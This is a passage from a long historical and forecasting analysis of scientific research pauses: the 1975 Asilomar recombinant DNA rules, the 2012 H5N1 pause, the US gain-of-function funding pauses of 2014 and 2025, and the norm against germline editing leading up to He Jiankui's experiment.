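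The third group, under Donald Brown, dealt with DNA from animals and other complex organisms. It put "shotgun" experiments, in which a researcher clones random pieces of a whole genome, into its highest hazard class. In 1974 the Berg committee had asked researchers only to weigh such work carefully. So although the conference ended the moratorium, it also set rules for many experiments the moratorium had not covered.

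Participants had trouble agreeing on how dangerous each experiment was. Berg later remarked that scientists readily acknowledged the risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack, whose telephone call had started the debate, admitted that he would probably have explained away his worries if he had needed the technique.

Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, offered a way past the disagreement. Until then most of the discussion had been about physical containment, the equipment and procedures that keep organisms inside the laboratory. Brenner championed biological containment, which means using bacteria, plasmids or viruses too weak to survive outside it. Each method adds protection if the other fails, because an accident does harm only if the organism escapes and then survives. A group of virus specialists worked late that night and had designed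 a safer carrier on paper by morning.

The final statement set out four levels of precaution, from minimal to high, and matched types of experiment to them according to estimated risk. It recommended that scientists keep deferring a small class of experiments that no available precautions could make safe enough, such as cloning toxin genes or DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

Biological containment was less reliable than its supporters thought. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, later developed strains of *E. coli* that needed nutrients they were unlikely to find outside a laboratory. Decades later, the geneticist George Church and his colleagues retested strains disabled in this way and found that the bacteria could live on the contents of burst ordinary *E. coli* cells.

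### The lawyers and the vote

A panel of lawyers spoke on the Wednesday evening. Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had written to Berg asking for a place on the programme, explained that people harmed by an escaped organism might sue the scientists responsible. Under strict liability, the plaintiffs might win without proving carelessness. He added that the secretary of labor might have authority over laboratory safety, which alarmed scientists used to NIH's lighter oversight.

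Four decades later, Berg still thought the lawyers' session had changed the outcome. In an interview for *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), he said that some scientists "blanched" and that most then felt they could not leave without making a recommendation. Dworkin also remembered the fear he had caused. But David Baltimore, one of the organisers, had already announced on the Monday that the committee would present guidelines on the last morning. The lawyers probably made participants more willing to accept rules that the committee already planned to propose.

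The organising committee stayed up that night writing a statement, and on Thursday Berg had until noon to get it approved. He did not want formal votes, but Brenner forced one by proposing that the meeting show whether it agreed that the pause was over and work should proceed with safeguards. Participants approved this overwhelmingly and then spent hours arguing about details. As the lunch bell rang, Berg asked for a show of hands on the whole document as a provisional statement. Cohen protested that he could not support something without seeing the wording.

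Four or five people voted against, including Cohen, Watson and Lederberg. Waclaw Szybalski and Philippe Kourilsky later said they had too. Watson had signed the 1974 request, but on the Tuesday he had called for an end to the moratorium without the restrictions Novick's group wanted. Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Lederberg had warned that the group's recommendations might become legislation.

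The organisers had expected to do much worse. Grace, who wrote her study for a research institute concerned with AI risk, concluded that they doubted until the end that the conference could reach any consensus. Her evidence comes from earlier histories, not from her own interviews with Berg and Baltimore. One organiser recalled that the committee had decided against a vote "because we thought we would be voted down." This is a recollection, but it fits how Berg behaved at the time. He presented the draft as the committee's own report to the Academy, which would not have needed the participants' approval, and tried to avoid ballots on the morning itself.

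The organisers may have made this mistake because they heard three days of loud objections and took the objectors for a majority. Or some people may have voted for a statement they disliked. Cohen said later that participants with contrary views had been afraid to say so, which would be what Kuran calls preference falsification. Anderson told Fredrickson that he had voted in favour because he had not had time to consider all the issues and could not be completely negative. Only a secret ballot could have shown how many others felt the same. Either way, the best-informed people in the field were wrong by a wide margin about how their colleagues would vote in public, only hours before the vote.

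The committee kept editing the statement after the vote, and some of those who had voted yes were unhappy about it. The biologist Robert Sinsheimer thought the published version differed in several significant respects from the one he had voted on.

### How long the rules lasted

The day after the conference, a new NIH advisory committee met for the first time and adopted the provisional statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. This changed what a forecaster needed to know, because compliance now depended on the NIH, which Baltimore said supplied more than 90% of the money for research. The American Cancer Society and the Howard Hughes Medical Institute agreed to follow the same rules.

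Companies were free to ignore the rules, but Berg and Baltimore both told Grace that companies followed them. Berg reasoned that neighbours would have picketed a company caught breaking them. This evidence comes from the organisers, as does the claim that everyone observed the moratorium. However, from 1972 NIH had shared Lewis's hybrid viruses only with researchers who signed an agreement to take precautions, and Fredrickson noted that a number of them failed to keep to it.

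The first serious objections to the NIH committee's work came from people who wanted stricter rules. The committee drafted guidelines in July 1975, and 48 biologists signed a petition complaining that the committee had substantially lowered the standard of safety. The committee went back to work, and NIH issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976.

The organisers expected these rules to loosen. They wrote in their 1975 statement that protection should be greatest at the beginning and that many of the hazards might prove less serious or less likely than they suspected. Singer wrote in 1976 that the rules would certainly change as knowledge accumulated. These are among the few forecasts from the episode that can be dated, and they were right about the direction of change but gave no timescale.

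NIH relaxed its guidelines more slowly than the science might have justified. In 1977, scientists at a conference in Falmouth dismissed the idea that *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, might turn into a dangerous gut pathogen, but NIH made no substantive changes until the end of 1978. Berg told Grace that after a year or two most people probably considered the guidelines unnecessary. If he was right, the rules lasted longer than the field's belief in the hazard, which would have been much less likely with a purely voluntary pause.

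The restrictions were steadily lifted after 1978. In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated and that good high schools taught some of them. By 2010, NIH had revised the guidelines nearly 30 times, and the committee that oversaw them had turned mainly to human gene therapy.

How long the restraint lasted therefore depends on what is counted. The moratorium lasted seven months, and the strict rules lasted until late 1978. Watson remembered waiting a couple of years to do the experiments he wanted. According to Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, Asilomar's legacy was its approach to self-regulation rather than its particular rules, and that approach lasted much longer. A forecaster who correctly predicted in 1975 that the rules would not last might well have missed that biologists would still be citing the conference as a model fifty years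 later.

### Cambridge and Congress

Many participants hoped that writing their own rules would keep outsiders from writing worse ones. Brenner warned repeatedly that if they did nothing, the public would condemn them and legislation would follow. Nobody can test that warning because they did act, though they still faced a political fight.

In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, held hearings on recombinant DNA. Singer came to defend the new NIH guidelines. The council imposed a three-month ban on the research anyway, later extended it to six, and created a review board with a minority of scientists. Similar disputes broke out in Ann Arbor and at the Pasteur Institute in Paris. Members of Congress introduced bills to control the research. Berg remembered a senator from Arkansas saying that he had never got through high school chemistry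 but believed this was the most dangerous work ever undertaken in the country. Opponents also went to court to stop the research.

Self-regulation did not satisfy the public, but it may be part of the reason Congress never passed a law to regulate the research. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had won the public's trust by raising the alarm themselves, and that the matter was resolved before a lasting opposition could form. But Fredrickson, who had to defend the guidelines at NIH, remembered "half a decade of recriminations and anxiety". Both men had reason to think well of the outcome, so Fredrickson's less flattering account is easier to believe.

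In a 2011 interview, Berg gave a different reason for the bills' failure. He said the founding of the biotechnology company Genentech and its first sale of stock had persuaded politicians that a ban would be commercially foolish. Genentech was founded in 1976, which fits the timing, but it first sold shares to the public in 1980, after NIH had begun to relax its rules. The prospect of an industry may well have mattered, but the share sale came too late to explain why Congress had not acted by 1978.

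The fight was foreseeable. Two of the lawyers at Asilomar, Harold Green and Alexander Capron, told the participants that government would insist on having a say. The letter from Science for the People showed that some biologists were ready to press for this. Irving Crawford, who attacked the moratorium in 1974, predicted that it would create a "burgeoning bureaucracy", and the NIH committee was still meeting in 1990. An outsider who read the press coverage in March 1975 had good reason to expect political trouble within two years, but could not have known that it would start in Cambridge.

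The fight also made the organisers less willing to try again. In 1985 an official at the National Science Foundation reported that Singer had said she would not touch another public policy issue for a hundred years, and that Baltimore and Watson were very negative about the aftermath. Baltimore was proud of the episode by 2003. A forecaster in the early 1980s should have treated this bitterness as evidence against biologists soon calling for another pause.

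### Whether scientists should have known better

Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments, and Berg knew of no documented harm to public health from any of them. He told Grace that many of his colleagues now say they should have known better. That could mean they reasoned badly from what they knew in 1975, or that they should have found out more before acting.

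On the first charge, the sceptics had a reasonable argument at the time. Bernard Davis, a bacteriologist at Harvard, wrote to Berg in September 1974 that bacteria already exchange DNA in nature, including in the human gut. He argued that if laboratory hybrids had any competitive advantage, they would already be common, so they should die out in the wild and endanger only laboratory workers. At Asilomar, Anderson and a colleague presented experiments suggesting that K-12 was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. But Davis's argument was weaker for combinations that might never have occurred in nature, such as a monkey virus joined to a bacterial plasmid, and biologists did not yet know how widely DNA moves between species.

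Baltimore recalled that when he and Berg, two of the organisers, discussed Berg's original experiment, they thought the probability of a hazard was small but could not argue that it was zero. Berg told Grace much the same about the committee. As with the one-off events Fischhoff discussed, the safe outcome cannot prove such an estimate wrong.

The second charge is harder to sustain because, as Fredrickson pointed out, the experiments that could settle the question were often the ones people feared. The slow relaxation after 1977 is easier to criticise than the caution of 1975, because by then the evidence was available.

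The rules might not have helped much if the worst fears had been right. Grace imagined organisms escaping about once a month and precautions that halved the rate. If each escape caused a brief stomach ache, the precautions would prevent half the harm. If a single escape could destroy civilisation, they would delay the disaster by about a month. Grace had no figures for actual escapes, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which published her study, noted that nobody had independently vetted its conclusions. Still, her example shows that containment made sense only for moderate dangers.

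### What the agenda left out

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the new methods in weapons. Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a social history of the controversy, objected that the organisers had also left out commercial uses and deliberate misuse, and had confined themselves to experiments the participants wanted to do. He thought they should have sought out specialists in infectious disease, environmental groups and workplace safety organisations, but conceded that the organisers would then have risked losing control of the discussion.

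Berg replied that the meeting had only three days to answer an urgent question about health, while weapons and human genetic engineering were far in the future. He said scientists would deal with those subjects as they became imminent. In their interviews with Grace, Berg added that scientists had felt they had no control over germ warfare, and Baltimore said they had not felt qualified to settle moral questions for everybody else. Both credited the narrow agenda with making agreement possible.

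Berg's defence is most persuasive on human genetic engineering, since the first known birth of babies from edited embryos came 43 years after the conference. It is less persuasive on commerce. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, noted that company representatives attended the conference, and that participants already hoped to make insulin in bacteria. Insulin made this way entered human trials in 1980. Berg recalled that Eli Lilly, the main producer of insulin, had sent someone, but the list of participants includes people from Merck, General Electric and Searle and nobody from Lilly, so he may have misremembered.

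The most awkward omission from the conference was weapons. Novick's group wrote that military use was perhaps the greatest danger of altering microbes and urged governments to ban it by treaty. Soon after the conference, Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency to ask whether the existing treaty on biological weapons covered recombinant DNA. After the Soviet Union fell, it emerged that Soviet scientists had used the technique to engineer weapons. The organisers had set aside one of the few dangers that proved real, although the conference could have done very little to stop a secret Soviet programme.

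## The bird flu pause of 2012 and the gain-of-function funding pause of 2014

Influenza researchers suspended some of their experiments in January 2012. Grady (2012) wrote in the New York Times article *Scientists to Pause Research on Deadly Strain of Bird Flu* that suspensions of biomedical research were "almost unheard of". She named only one other in the United States, the recombinant DNA moratorium.

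Less than three years later, the US government imposed its own pause on a wider set of virus experiments without waiting for scientists to agree. By then, the organisers of the 2012 pause had argued in print that their research should resume, and scientists were openly split over whether such experiments were worth the risk.

### The voluntary pause of 2012

In 2011 two laboratories produced versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Ron Fouchier led one group, at Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other, at the University of Wisconsin and the University of Tokyo. H5N1 kills many of the people it infects but does not pass easily between them, so critics feared that the new viruses might escape, or that someone might use the published results to make a weapon. According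 to Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012), the US government asked *Science* and *Nature* on 20 December 2011 to print only the main conclusions of the two studies. It was following the advice of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of experts on research that others might misuse.

A month later, on 20 January 2012, 39 flu researchers from around the world announced in both journals that they would pause some H5N1 research for 60 days. According to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* (2012), from CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, they would do no work leading to H5N1 viruses that spread more easily among mammals, and no experiments with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Fouchier and Kawaoka both signed, but the pause did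 not affect the publication of their two finished papers.

Berg's committee asked for a stop in 1974 because its members did not know whether the experiments were safe, whereas the 2012 signatories maintained that theirs were. They wrote of a "perceived fear" of an accident and assured the public that well-trained people had done the work in secure laboratories. Fouchier told *Science*'s news service that it was a pity things had come to this, and acknowledged that the organisers had worried the government might stop the research. *Science* also reported that Paul Keim, who chaired the NSABB, had promoted the idea of a pause along with Fouchier and Kawaoka. Flu researchers' views on the danger of their work would have given an observer no reason to expect a pause, so it would have been more useful to ask whether they feared government intervention enough to stop first.

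Compliance was easier to predict than in 1974, because the scientists leading this research had announced the pause themselves. The US agencies that conducted or funded such work promised to observe it too. One of them, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), had sponsored both ferret studies, so the laboratory in Rotterdam also had reason to consider the US government's position, despite being outside the United States.

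Michael Osterholm, an NSABB member, predicted on the day the pause began that it would last longer than the planned 60 days. He praised the pause but called it "overambitious" to expect an international plan in that time. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, said that the researchers had been wary of an open-ended stop and that 60 days was a reasonable start.

Osterholm was proved right within a month. On 16–17 February, a meeting convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended continuing the pause until authorities had clarified the safety and security conditions for the work, and the researchers agreed. The pause now depended on a condition instead of a date, and governments took different lengths of time to meet it. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The Pause on Avian H5N1 Influenza Virus Transmission Research Should Be Ended*, argued that it was unreasonable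 to wait for every country. A Dutch commission had found Fouchier's existing safeguards adequate, Canada had decided that such viruses required laboratories of the highest containment level, and the United States had not yet published its conclusions. The three proposed that scientists resume work wherever their own government and institution had approved the conditions.

The pause ended in January 2013 after about a year, six times the planned length. *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, the researchers' letter announcing the end, accepted that the work carried risks but argued that the benefits were greater, because an H5N1 virus able to spread among mammals might emerge in nature anyway. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that the US government published new rules in February for research on certain pathogens, including H5N1.

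### Accidents and rival statements in 2014

In June 2014 a lapse at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) exposed as many as 75 of its scientists to anthrax (Akst, *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*). A few weeks later, Food and Drug Administration employees found forgotten vials of smallpox in storage. In July the CDC disclosed that one of its laboratories had sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research* (Shea, 2014), a briefing for Congress, reported that officials investigating such breaches found undeclared pathogens in insecure rooms at some laboratories, some workers who had lacked protection, and staff who had not followed approved procedures. The CDC's director said the failures might indicate carelessness among people who regularly handled dangerous pathogens.

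None of these accidents came from a gain-of-function experiment. The obvious response was to tighten laboratory safety, and in August the White House asked federal laboratories to check their stocks and procedures. But the accidents also weakened flu researchers' 2012 assurance that trained people in secure laboratories could keep dangerous viruses contained.

On 14 July, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, then at Harvard, and other critics of gain-of-function research issued a statement as the Cambridge Working Group. Citing the smallpox, anthrax and bird flu incidents, they asked scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until someone had made a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks and benefits and compared the experiments with safer approaches.

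Within weeks a rival group, Scientists for Science, replied that laboratories could do such work safely and that it was essential to understanding disease. The group argued that the benefits of basic research arrive slowly and unexpectedly, which makes any calculation of risks and benefits unreliable. It said the best protection was to run high-containment laboratories well, rather than limit the types of experiment. The Cambridge group cited Asilomar as a model to update, while Scientists for Science contrasted it with 2014, when pathogen research was already heavily regulated.

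The underlying disagreement was about how to weigh a rare disaster against ordinary scientific gains. A new flu strain that escaped could start a pandemic, whereas an anthrax accident threatens the people in and around one building, so even a tiny chance of a flu escape might outweigh a good deal of useful knowledge. Fouchier and colleagues had argued in 2012 that transmission experiments would show health authorities which changes in wild viruses to look for and help them choose vaccine candidates. Critics thought safer methods could provide much of the same benefit. Neither side could reliably estimate the chance of an escape or the value of the warnings.

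A voluntary stop like the one in 1974 was therefore very unlikely by August. The critics of Berg's moratorium had complained individually, but in 2014 a virologist who wanted to continue could point to an organised group of colleagues who agreed. In Granovetter's terms, so many people had high thresholds that a few early volunteers could not start a cascade. However, both groups wanted further discussion, so the safest prediction in late July was that some official body would hold a review.

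### What the government stopped and what it only requested

The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) jointly announced a review and a pause on 17 October 2014. A later HHS page dates the White House announcement to 16 October, but the document itself is dated the 17th.

Under the terms of U.S. Government (2014), agencies would release no new money for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful, or more transmissible through the air, in mammals. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) Researchers could still test naturally occurring viruses, unless the tests were likely to have that effect. The head of a funding agency could make an exception for work urgently needed to protect public health or national security.

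The government only encouraged other researchers to stop, both those who already held federal money for such work and those with other funders. For those with federal money, the request was stronger than it sounds. Shea reported that agencies had directed their contractors to stop the work, and that NIAID had written about the pause to at least 14 institutions holding 18 grants or contracts. A scientist who ignored such a letter would soon need the same agency to renew the grant.

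The pause affected a very small part of American science. It halted 21 projects, according to NIH's director, Francis Collins, whereas NIAID alone had issued 1,008 grants in the 2013 financial year. Collins said when the pause ended that NIH had exempted ten of the projects, five on influenza and five on MERS, so those ten resumed while the pause was still in force.

The effect of a funding pause depends less on whether scientists obey than on which projects the funder decides to include. In 2016, an ad hoc NIH committee was still deciding whether particular projects were too dangerous to fund. U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how the committee discussed proposed experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to this campaign group, which is critical of such research, members raised concerns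 but relied on assumptions and let the work proceed. Although the group has a case to argue, the rule itself made such decisions difficult, because officials had to predict what an experiment would produce and experts could disagree about the same proposal. An observer in 2014 could have been almost sure that grantees would not openly defy the pause, and still not have known how much of the feared research it would prevent.

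### Who expected the pause

The White House cited recent biosafety incidents and the need to keep pace with new technology as its reasons for the funding pause. It did not say when officials began to consider a pause, who proposed it or what alternatives they rejected.

The Cambridge group had asked for an assessment of risks, benefits and ways to reduce the risks, along with a comparison with safer methods. The government promised all of this in the October document, so officials may have adopted the critics' framing, although anyone reviewing dangerous research would probably ask similar questions. Officials had also worked out an exemption clause, a sequence of two advisory bodies and a nine-month timetable. Several agencies probably spent weeks agreeing on these details, in which case some officials knew in September that a pause was likely.

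People outside those discussions had good reason to expect something milder. In September the government issued new rules on dual-use research, which can be used for harm as well as good. Akst thought it notable that the rules left out gain-of-function work. Shea pointed out that the government had not used a funding moratorium to address any of the concerns about misuse of biology that had arisen since 2001. It had preferred guidelines under which each institution reviewed its own proposals.

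*Nature* reported that the October announcement surprised many researchers. Serving on the NSABB, which the plan put in charge of the review, probably gave little inside knowledge, because the board had not met for nearly two years and NIH had replaced almost half of its members that summer. Predictions made before the announcement are as hard to find as they were for 1974.

Afterwards, journalists found the pause easy to explain. Smithsonian magazine's *The White House Just Asked Scientists to Stop Trying to Make Diseases* (2014) presented it as a response to the accidents with smallpox, anthrax and bird flu, and also mentioned the CDC's trouble with Ebola in Dallas, where a potential patient had boarded an aeroplane. Ebola may have made officials keener to look careful, but the White House did not mention it, and nobody in July could have counted on the Dallas case. The accidents made some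 response likely, but not a funding pause in particular.

### The four questions in January, July and September

The next table gives rough chances that the US government would stop funding a named class of gain-of-function research before the end of 2014. The figures for officials are the least certain because they depend on a guess about when drafting began.

| Date in 2014 | Reader of the public record | Virologist involved in the debate | Official working on the issue |
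|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Late July | 6% | 7% | 20% |
| Late September | 4% | 5% | 65% |

By January 2014, American biomedical research had seen two notable suspensions in 40 years, if we add the 2012 pause to Grady's count. That is a rate of about 5% a year across all fields, and scientists had called both suspensions voluntarily. The chance of a funding pause in any one field had to be lower. The flu researchers had resumed work a year earlier, and the government had responded with rules instead of a ban.

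A public call from scientists was much more likely, perhaps one chance in three. The ferret studies had created an organised opposition, and in December 2013 more than 50 scientists had asked the European Commission to examine the risks and benefits of such work. But nobody could have predicted the month, because the accidents that gave the Cambridge group its opportunity had not yet happened.

By late July the call had been made, and the accidents had embarrassed the agencies responsible for laboratory safety. An outsider had reason to triple the January estimate. The new estimate would still have been low because scientists were publicly divided, and a government facing divided experts can order a review without stopping anything. An official could have known whether anyone in the White House was considering more than a review.

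By late September 2014, an outsider should have become less confident that a funding pause would come that year. Fewer months remained, the summer's lab accidents were fading from the news, and the new dual-use rules had come out without mentioning gain-of-function research. Yet officials were probably drafting the announcement of the pause by then.

Virologists had little advantage in predicting the 2014 funding pause because the government made the decision, whereas biologists had made the 1974 decision themselves. Fouchier or Lipsitch could have told an observer what each side thought, but not what OSTP intended. A forecaster would have learned more from a well-connected official, even one who knew little about viruses.

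Compliance was almost certain at all three dates for new federal money, because an agency only had to withhold it. Voluntary compliance was much harder to judge, because scientists with other funders faced no penalty for continuing, many disagreed with the critics, and no agency published a count of how many stopped. Shea warned that researchers might leave the field or that the work might move to countries with fewer restrictions.

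In October the government estimated that the whole process would take less than a year. An observer had good reason to doubt this. The 2012 pause had lasted six times as long as planned, even though the people running it wanted to get back to work. The new plan required two advisory bodies to finish their work and several agencies to agree on a policy. An observer could reasonably have put the chance of the pause ending on time at one in four.

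### From the planned year to December 2017

The plan allowed six months for the advisory bodies and three for writing the policy. The NSABB delivered its final recommendations in May 2016, 19 months after the announcement. The White House issued guidance to agencies in January 2017, shortly before President Obama left office. HHS adopted its own version on 19 December 2017, and NIH lifted the pause the same day, after 38 months.

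One likely reason for the delay is that only the US government could end the 2014 pause, and its officials lost little by waiting. The flu researchers in 2012 wanted to resume their experiments and could end their pause themselves, which they did after a year, once they decided that enough governments had settled the conditions. The exemptions may have added to the delay, since the projects with the strongest case for urgency could go ahead without a finished policy.

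The HHS framework brought back decisions on individual projects. Officials from across the department reviewed proposals expected to create or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, and NIH took their advice before deciding whether to fund them. In early 2019 *Science* reported that the reviewers had approved H5N1 projects in Kawaoka's and Fouchier's laboratories. These two groups' work had started the dispute, and the pause delayed their experiments by some years but did not prevent them.

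*White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), a *Science* report reproduced by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, describes rules that the Biden administration released in May 2024, under which more experiments would need special review. The COVID-19 pandemic and concern about US-funded studies in Wuhan prompted the change. Those studies manipulated bat viruses distantly related to the one that causes COVID-19. The new rules expanded review, but they were narrower than a proposal from the year before.

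### The 2025 order

President Trump replaced that approach in May 2025. In his executive order, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), he accused the Biden administration of allowing dangerous gain-of-function research with too little oversight. The order suspended federal funding for such work while officials wrote a new policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reported that NIH also withdrew its instructions for applying the 2024 rules. By 9 May, no other agency had told the institutions it funded what to do.

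An outsider could have foreseen this order more easily than the 2014 pause. The three previous administrations had all restricted gain-of-function research in some way (Reason, 2025). Jay Bhattacharya, who became NIH's director, had pledged at his confirmation hearing in March to introduce strong oversight of the research NIH supports. The decision still belonged to a few officials, but one of them had said publicly which way he leaned. His pledge gave little idea of how many experiments the order would cover.

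The 2025 pause covered much more than the 2014 pause. In June 2025, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) announced steps to terminate or suspend projects. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reported that 40 projects had been paused, about half of them on tuberculosis. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so it differs greatly from the pandemic viruses that had worried the Cambridge group. Huxiu also reported that officials had halted some antibody studies.

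The order gave OSTP 120 days, until early September 2025, to produce the new policy. OSTP missed the deadline by more than ten months. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) is dated 20 July, and the administration released it on 28 July.

The policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" on any biological agent, whereas the 2014 pause applied to three kinds of virus. A project falls under the ban only if it aims at, achieves or carries a substantial risk of at least one of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible or changing which hosts it infects. It must also be capable of causing serious harm to society, for instance to public health, agriculture or the economy. A new independent body reviews any project that might meet the definition, and agencies can fund the project only if the reviewers find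 that it does not. Violators can lose their federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded research, although an interagency group will consider further measures, including legislation.

NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called the new policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of such work, welcomed it. His *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) reads the policy as forbidding experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. If he is right, work that the government cleared under the 2017 framework would no longer qualify for federal money.

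Other scientists were less sure what the policy forbids. Lipsitch, who had helped lead the call for restraint in 2014, said officials could apply it in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. He had a point, because a footnote calls for weighing possible medical benefits against possible harm, and reviewers could do that very differently. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM) objected that the ban covered such broad categories that it would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Allen Segal, an ASM officer, wanted the government to spend money on facilities and training instead.

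The policy did not end the suspension. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) told researchers that the flagged projects would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. The suspension can end only when agencies have published their guidance and the review body has been set up. The policy allowed 90 days to set up the body. It allowed 120 days for the guidance in one passage and 180 in another, so the guidance was due in either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027.

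In late November, after the earlier date had passed, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed the policy as a future change and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance. The list may have lagged behind the agencies by a few days, but if it was up to date, the suspension had lasted more than 18 months, although the order's timetable called for the new policy after four.

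## Germline editing before and after He Jiankui

In 2014 virologists disagreed openly about whether their experiments were safe enough to do. Experts on germline editing disagreed much less, and by 2018 most of them thought that nobody should yet use it to make a baby. He Jiankui did so anyway. A forecaster could have asked whether somebody would break this norm and whether governments would respond to a breach with a formal moratorium. Good reasons to expect a breach would not have justified expecting a moratorium, because people can condemn an act without agreeing on what to do about it.

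### The norm before the breach

In 1997 the Council of Europe opened the Oviedo Convention, on human rights and biomedicine, for signature. Article 13 permits changes to the human genome only for prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and only if they do not aim to alter the genome of any descendants. Hildt (2016), in *Human Germline Interventions*, cited Article 13 as an example of a broad consensus against altering the germline, at least in Western countries. But the convention binds only the countries that ratified it, and neither China nor the United States did.

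Estimates of how many countries had their own bans on germline editing varied. *A Tipping Point on Human Germline Modification?* (2015), by the Center for Genetics and Society, which opposes the practice, put the number above 40. *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) counted about 30 countries whose laws directly or indirectly barred it. Some of the rules were vague. *The untold story of the ‘circle of trust’* (Cohen, 2019), an investigation for *Science*, said that regulations in many countries, including China, "arguably" prohibited germline editing. Since late 2015, Congress has barred the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) from considering applications to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. The ban is a clause in a spending law, so it lapses unless Congress renews it.

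Scientists added their own appeals in March 2015. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence, had by then made editing cheap and easy, and rumours were circulating that someone had used it on human embryos. On 12 March, Edward Lanphier, Fyodor Urnov and three colleagues published a comment in *Nature* predicting that papers on edited embryos would appear shortly. Scientific American's *DNA Editing of Human Embryos Alarms Scientists* reported that they asked scientists to agree not to modify human embryos, even for research. All five worked on editing somatic cells, the body cells whose changes a patient's children do not inherit, and they feared that a public outcry about embryos would hold back their own field. Lanphier ran a company developing such treatments and chaired the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, a trade body with some 200 members. According to Akst's *Call for Germline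 Editing Moratorium*, he said the comment reflected the views of the whole organisation.

A week later a group that included David Baltimore, Paul Berg and Jennifer Doudna made a narrower request in *Science*. Baltimore and Berg had helped to organise Asilomar, and Doudna's laboratory had shown in 2012 how to turn CRISPR into an editing tool. A table of ethics statements in *Moral reasons to edit the human genome* records that the group "strongly discouraged" attempts at clinical use but supported research. *Emerging ethical perspectives in the clustered regularly interspaced short palindromic repeats*, a review of the debate, says they already knew that a paper by Chinese scientists was coming. That paper appeared in April and reported that Junjiu Huang of Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou had edited embryos that could not have developed into babies. Leading Western journals had rejected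 his work, partly on ethical grounds, according to MIT Technology Review's *Years before CRISPR babies, this man was the first* (2018).

Researchers soon ignored Lanphier's wider request. By early 2017 several Chinese groups had published work on edited embryos. The request not to start pregnancies seemed to hold, and other bodies repeated it. The International Society for Stem Cell Research called for a moratorium on clinical use. The organisers of a December 2015 international summit wrote that it would be "irresponsible to proceed" until scientists had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. An outsider could have concluded that scientists would keep editing embryos in dishes but would not implant them.

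In February 2017 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine shifted the emphasis by concluding that clinical trials "might be permitted" under strict criteria, which it admitted were "necessarily vague". It preferred national regulation and voluntary self-regulation to an international ban. The ethics paper *Do CRISPR Germline Ethics Statements Cut It?* described this conclusion as "surprising to some", although the committee still held that nobody should proceed now. In July 2018 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in Britain published a similar report. The guidance to scientists was still to wait, but some commentators thought the Academies committee had weakened the summit organisers' condition that society agree first.

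### He's experiment and the people who knew

He Jiankui, a 33-year-old biophysicist at a new university in Shenzhen, had trained in the United States and specialised in sequencing DNA. Few people outside China had heard of him. On 10 June 2017 two couples came to his university to discuss joining a trial, and six more joined later. The husbands had HIV, which drugs kept under control. Sperm washing, a standard step, would stop them from passing on the virus at conception. The editing was meant to protect the children later in life by disabling CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells.

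This was a weak medical reason for a risky procedure. People have other ways to avoid HIV, and Lander and colleagues pointed out that losing CCR5 seems to make some other infections, including influenza, more dangerous. A first attempt at pregnancy failed, but by April 2018 a woman was pregnant, and she gave birth to twin girls that October. By He's account, only one twin had the edit in both copies of the gene, so the other would not be protected from HIV even if the edit worked as intended.

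Ryan Ferrell, a publicist whom He hired, later listed about 60 people outside the study who had known or suspected what was happening. Cohen traced what several of them had heard:

| Person | What He disclosed, or what they saw | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Deem, He's former PhD adviser | Attended the June 2017 consent meeting | Under investigation by his university in 2019 and would not talk to Cohen |
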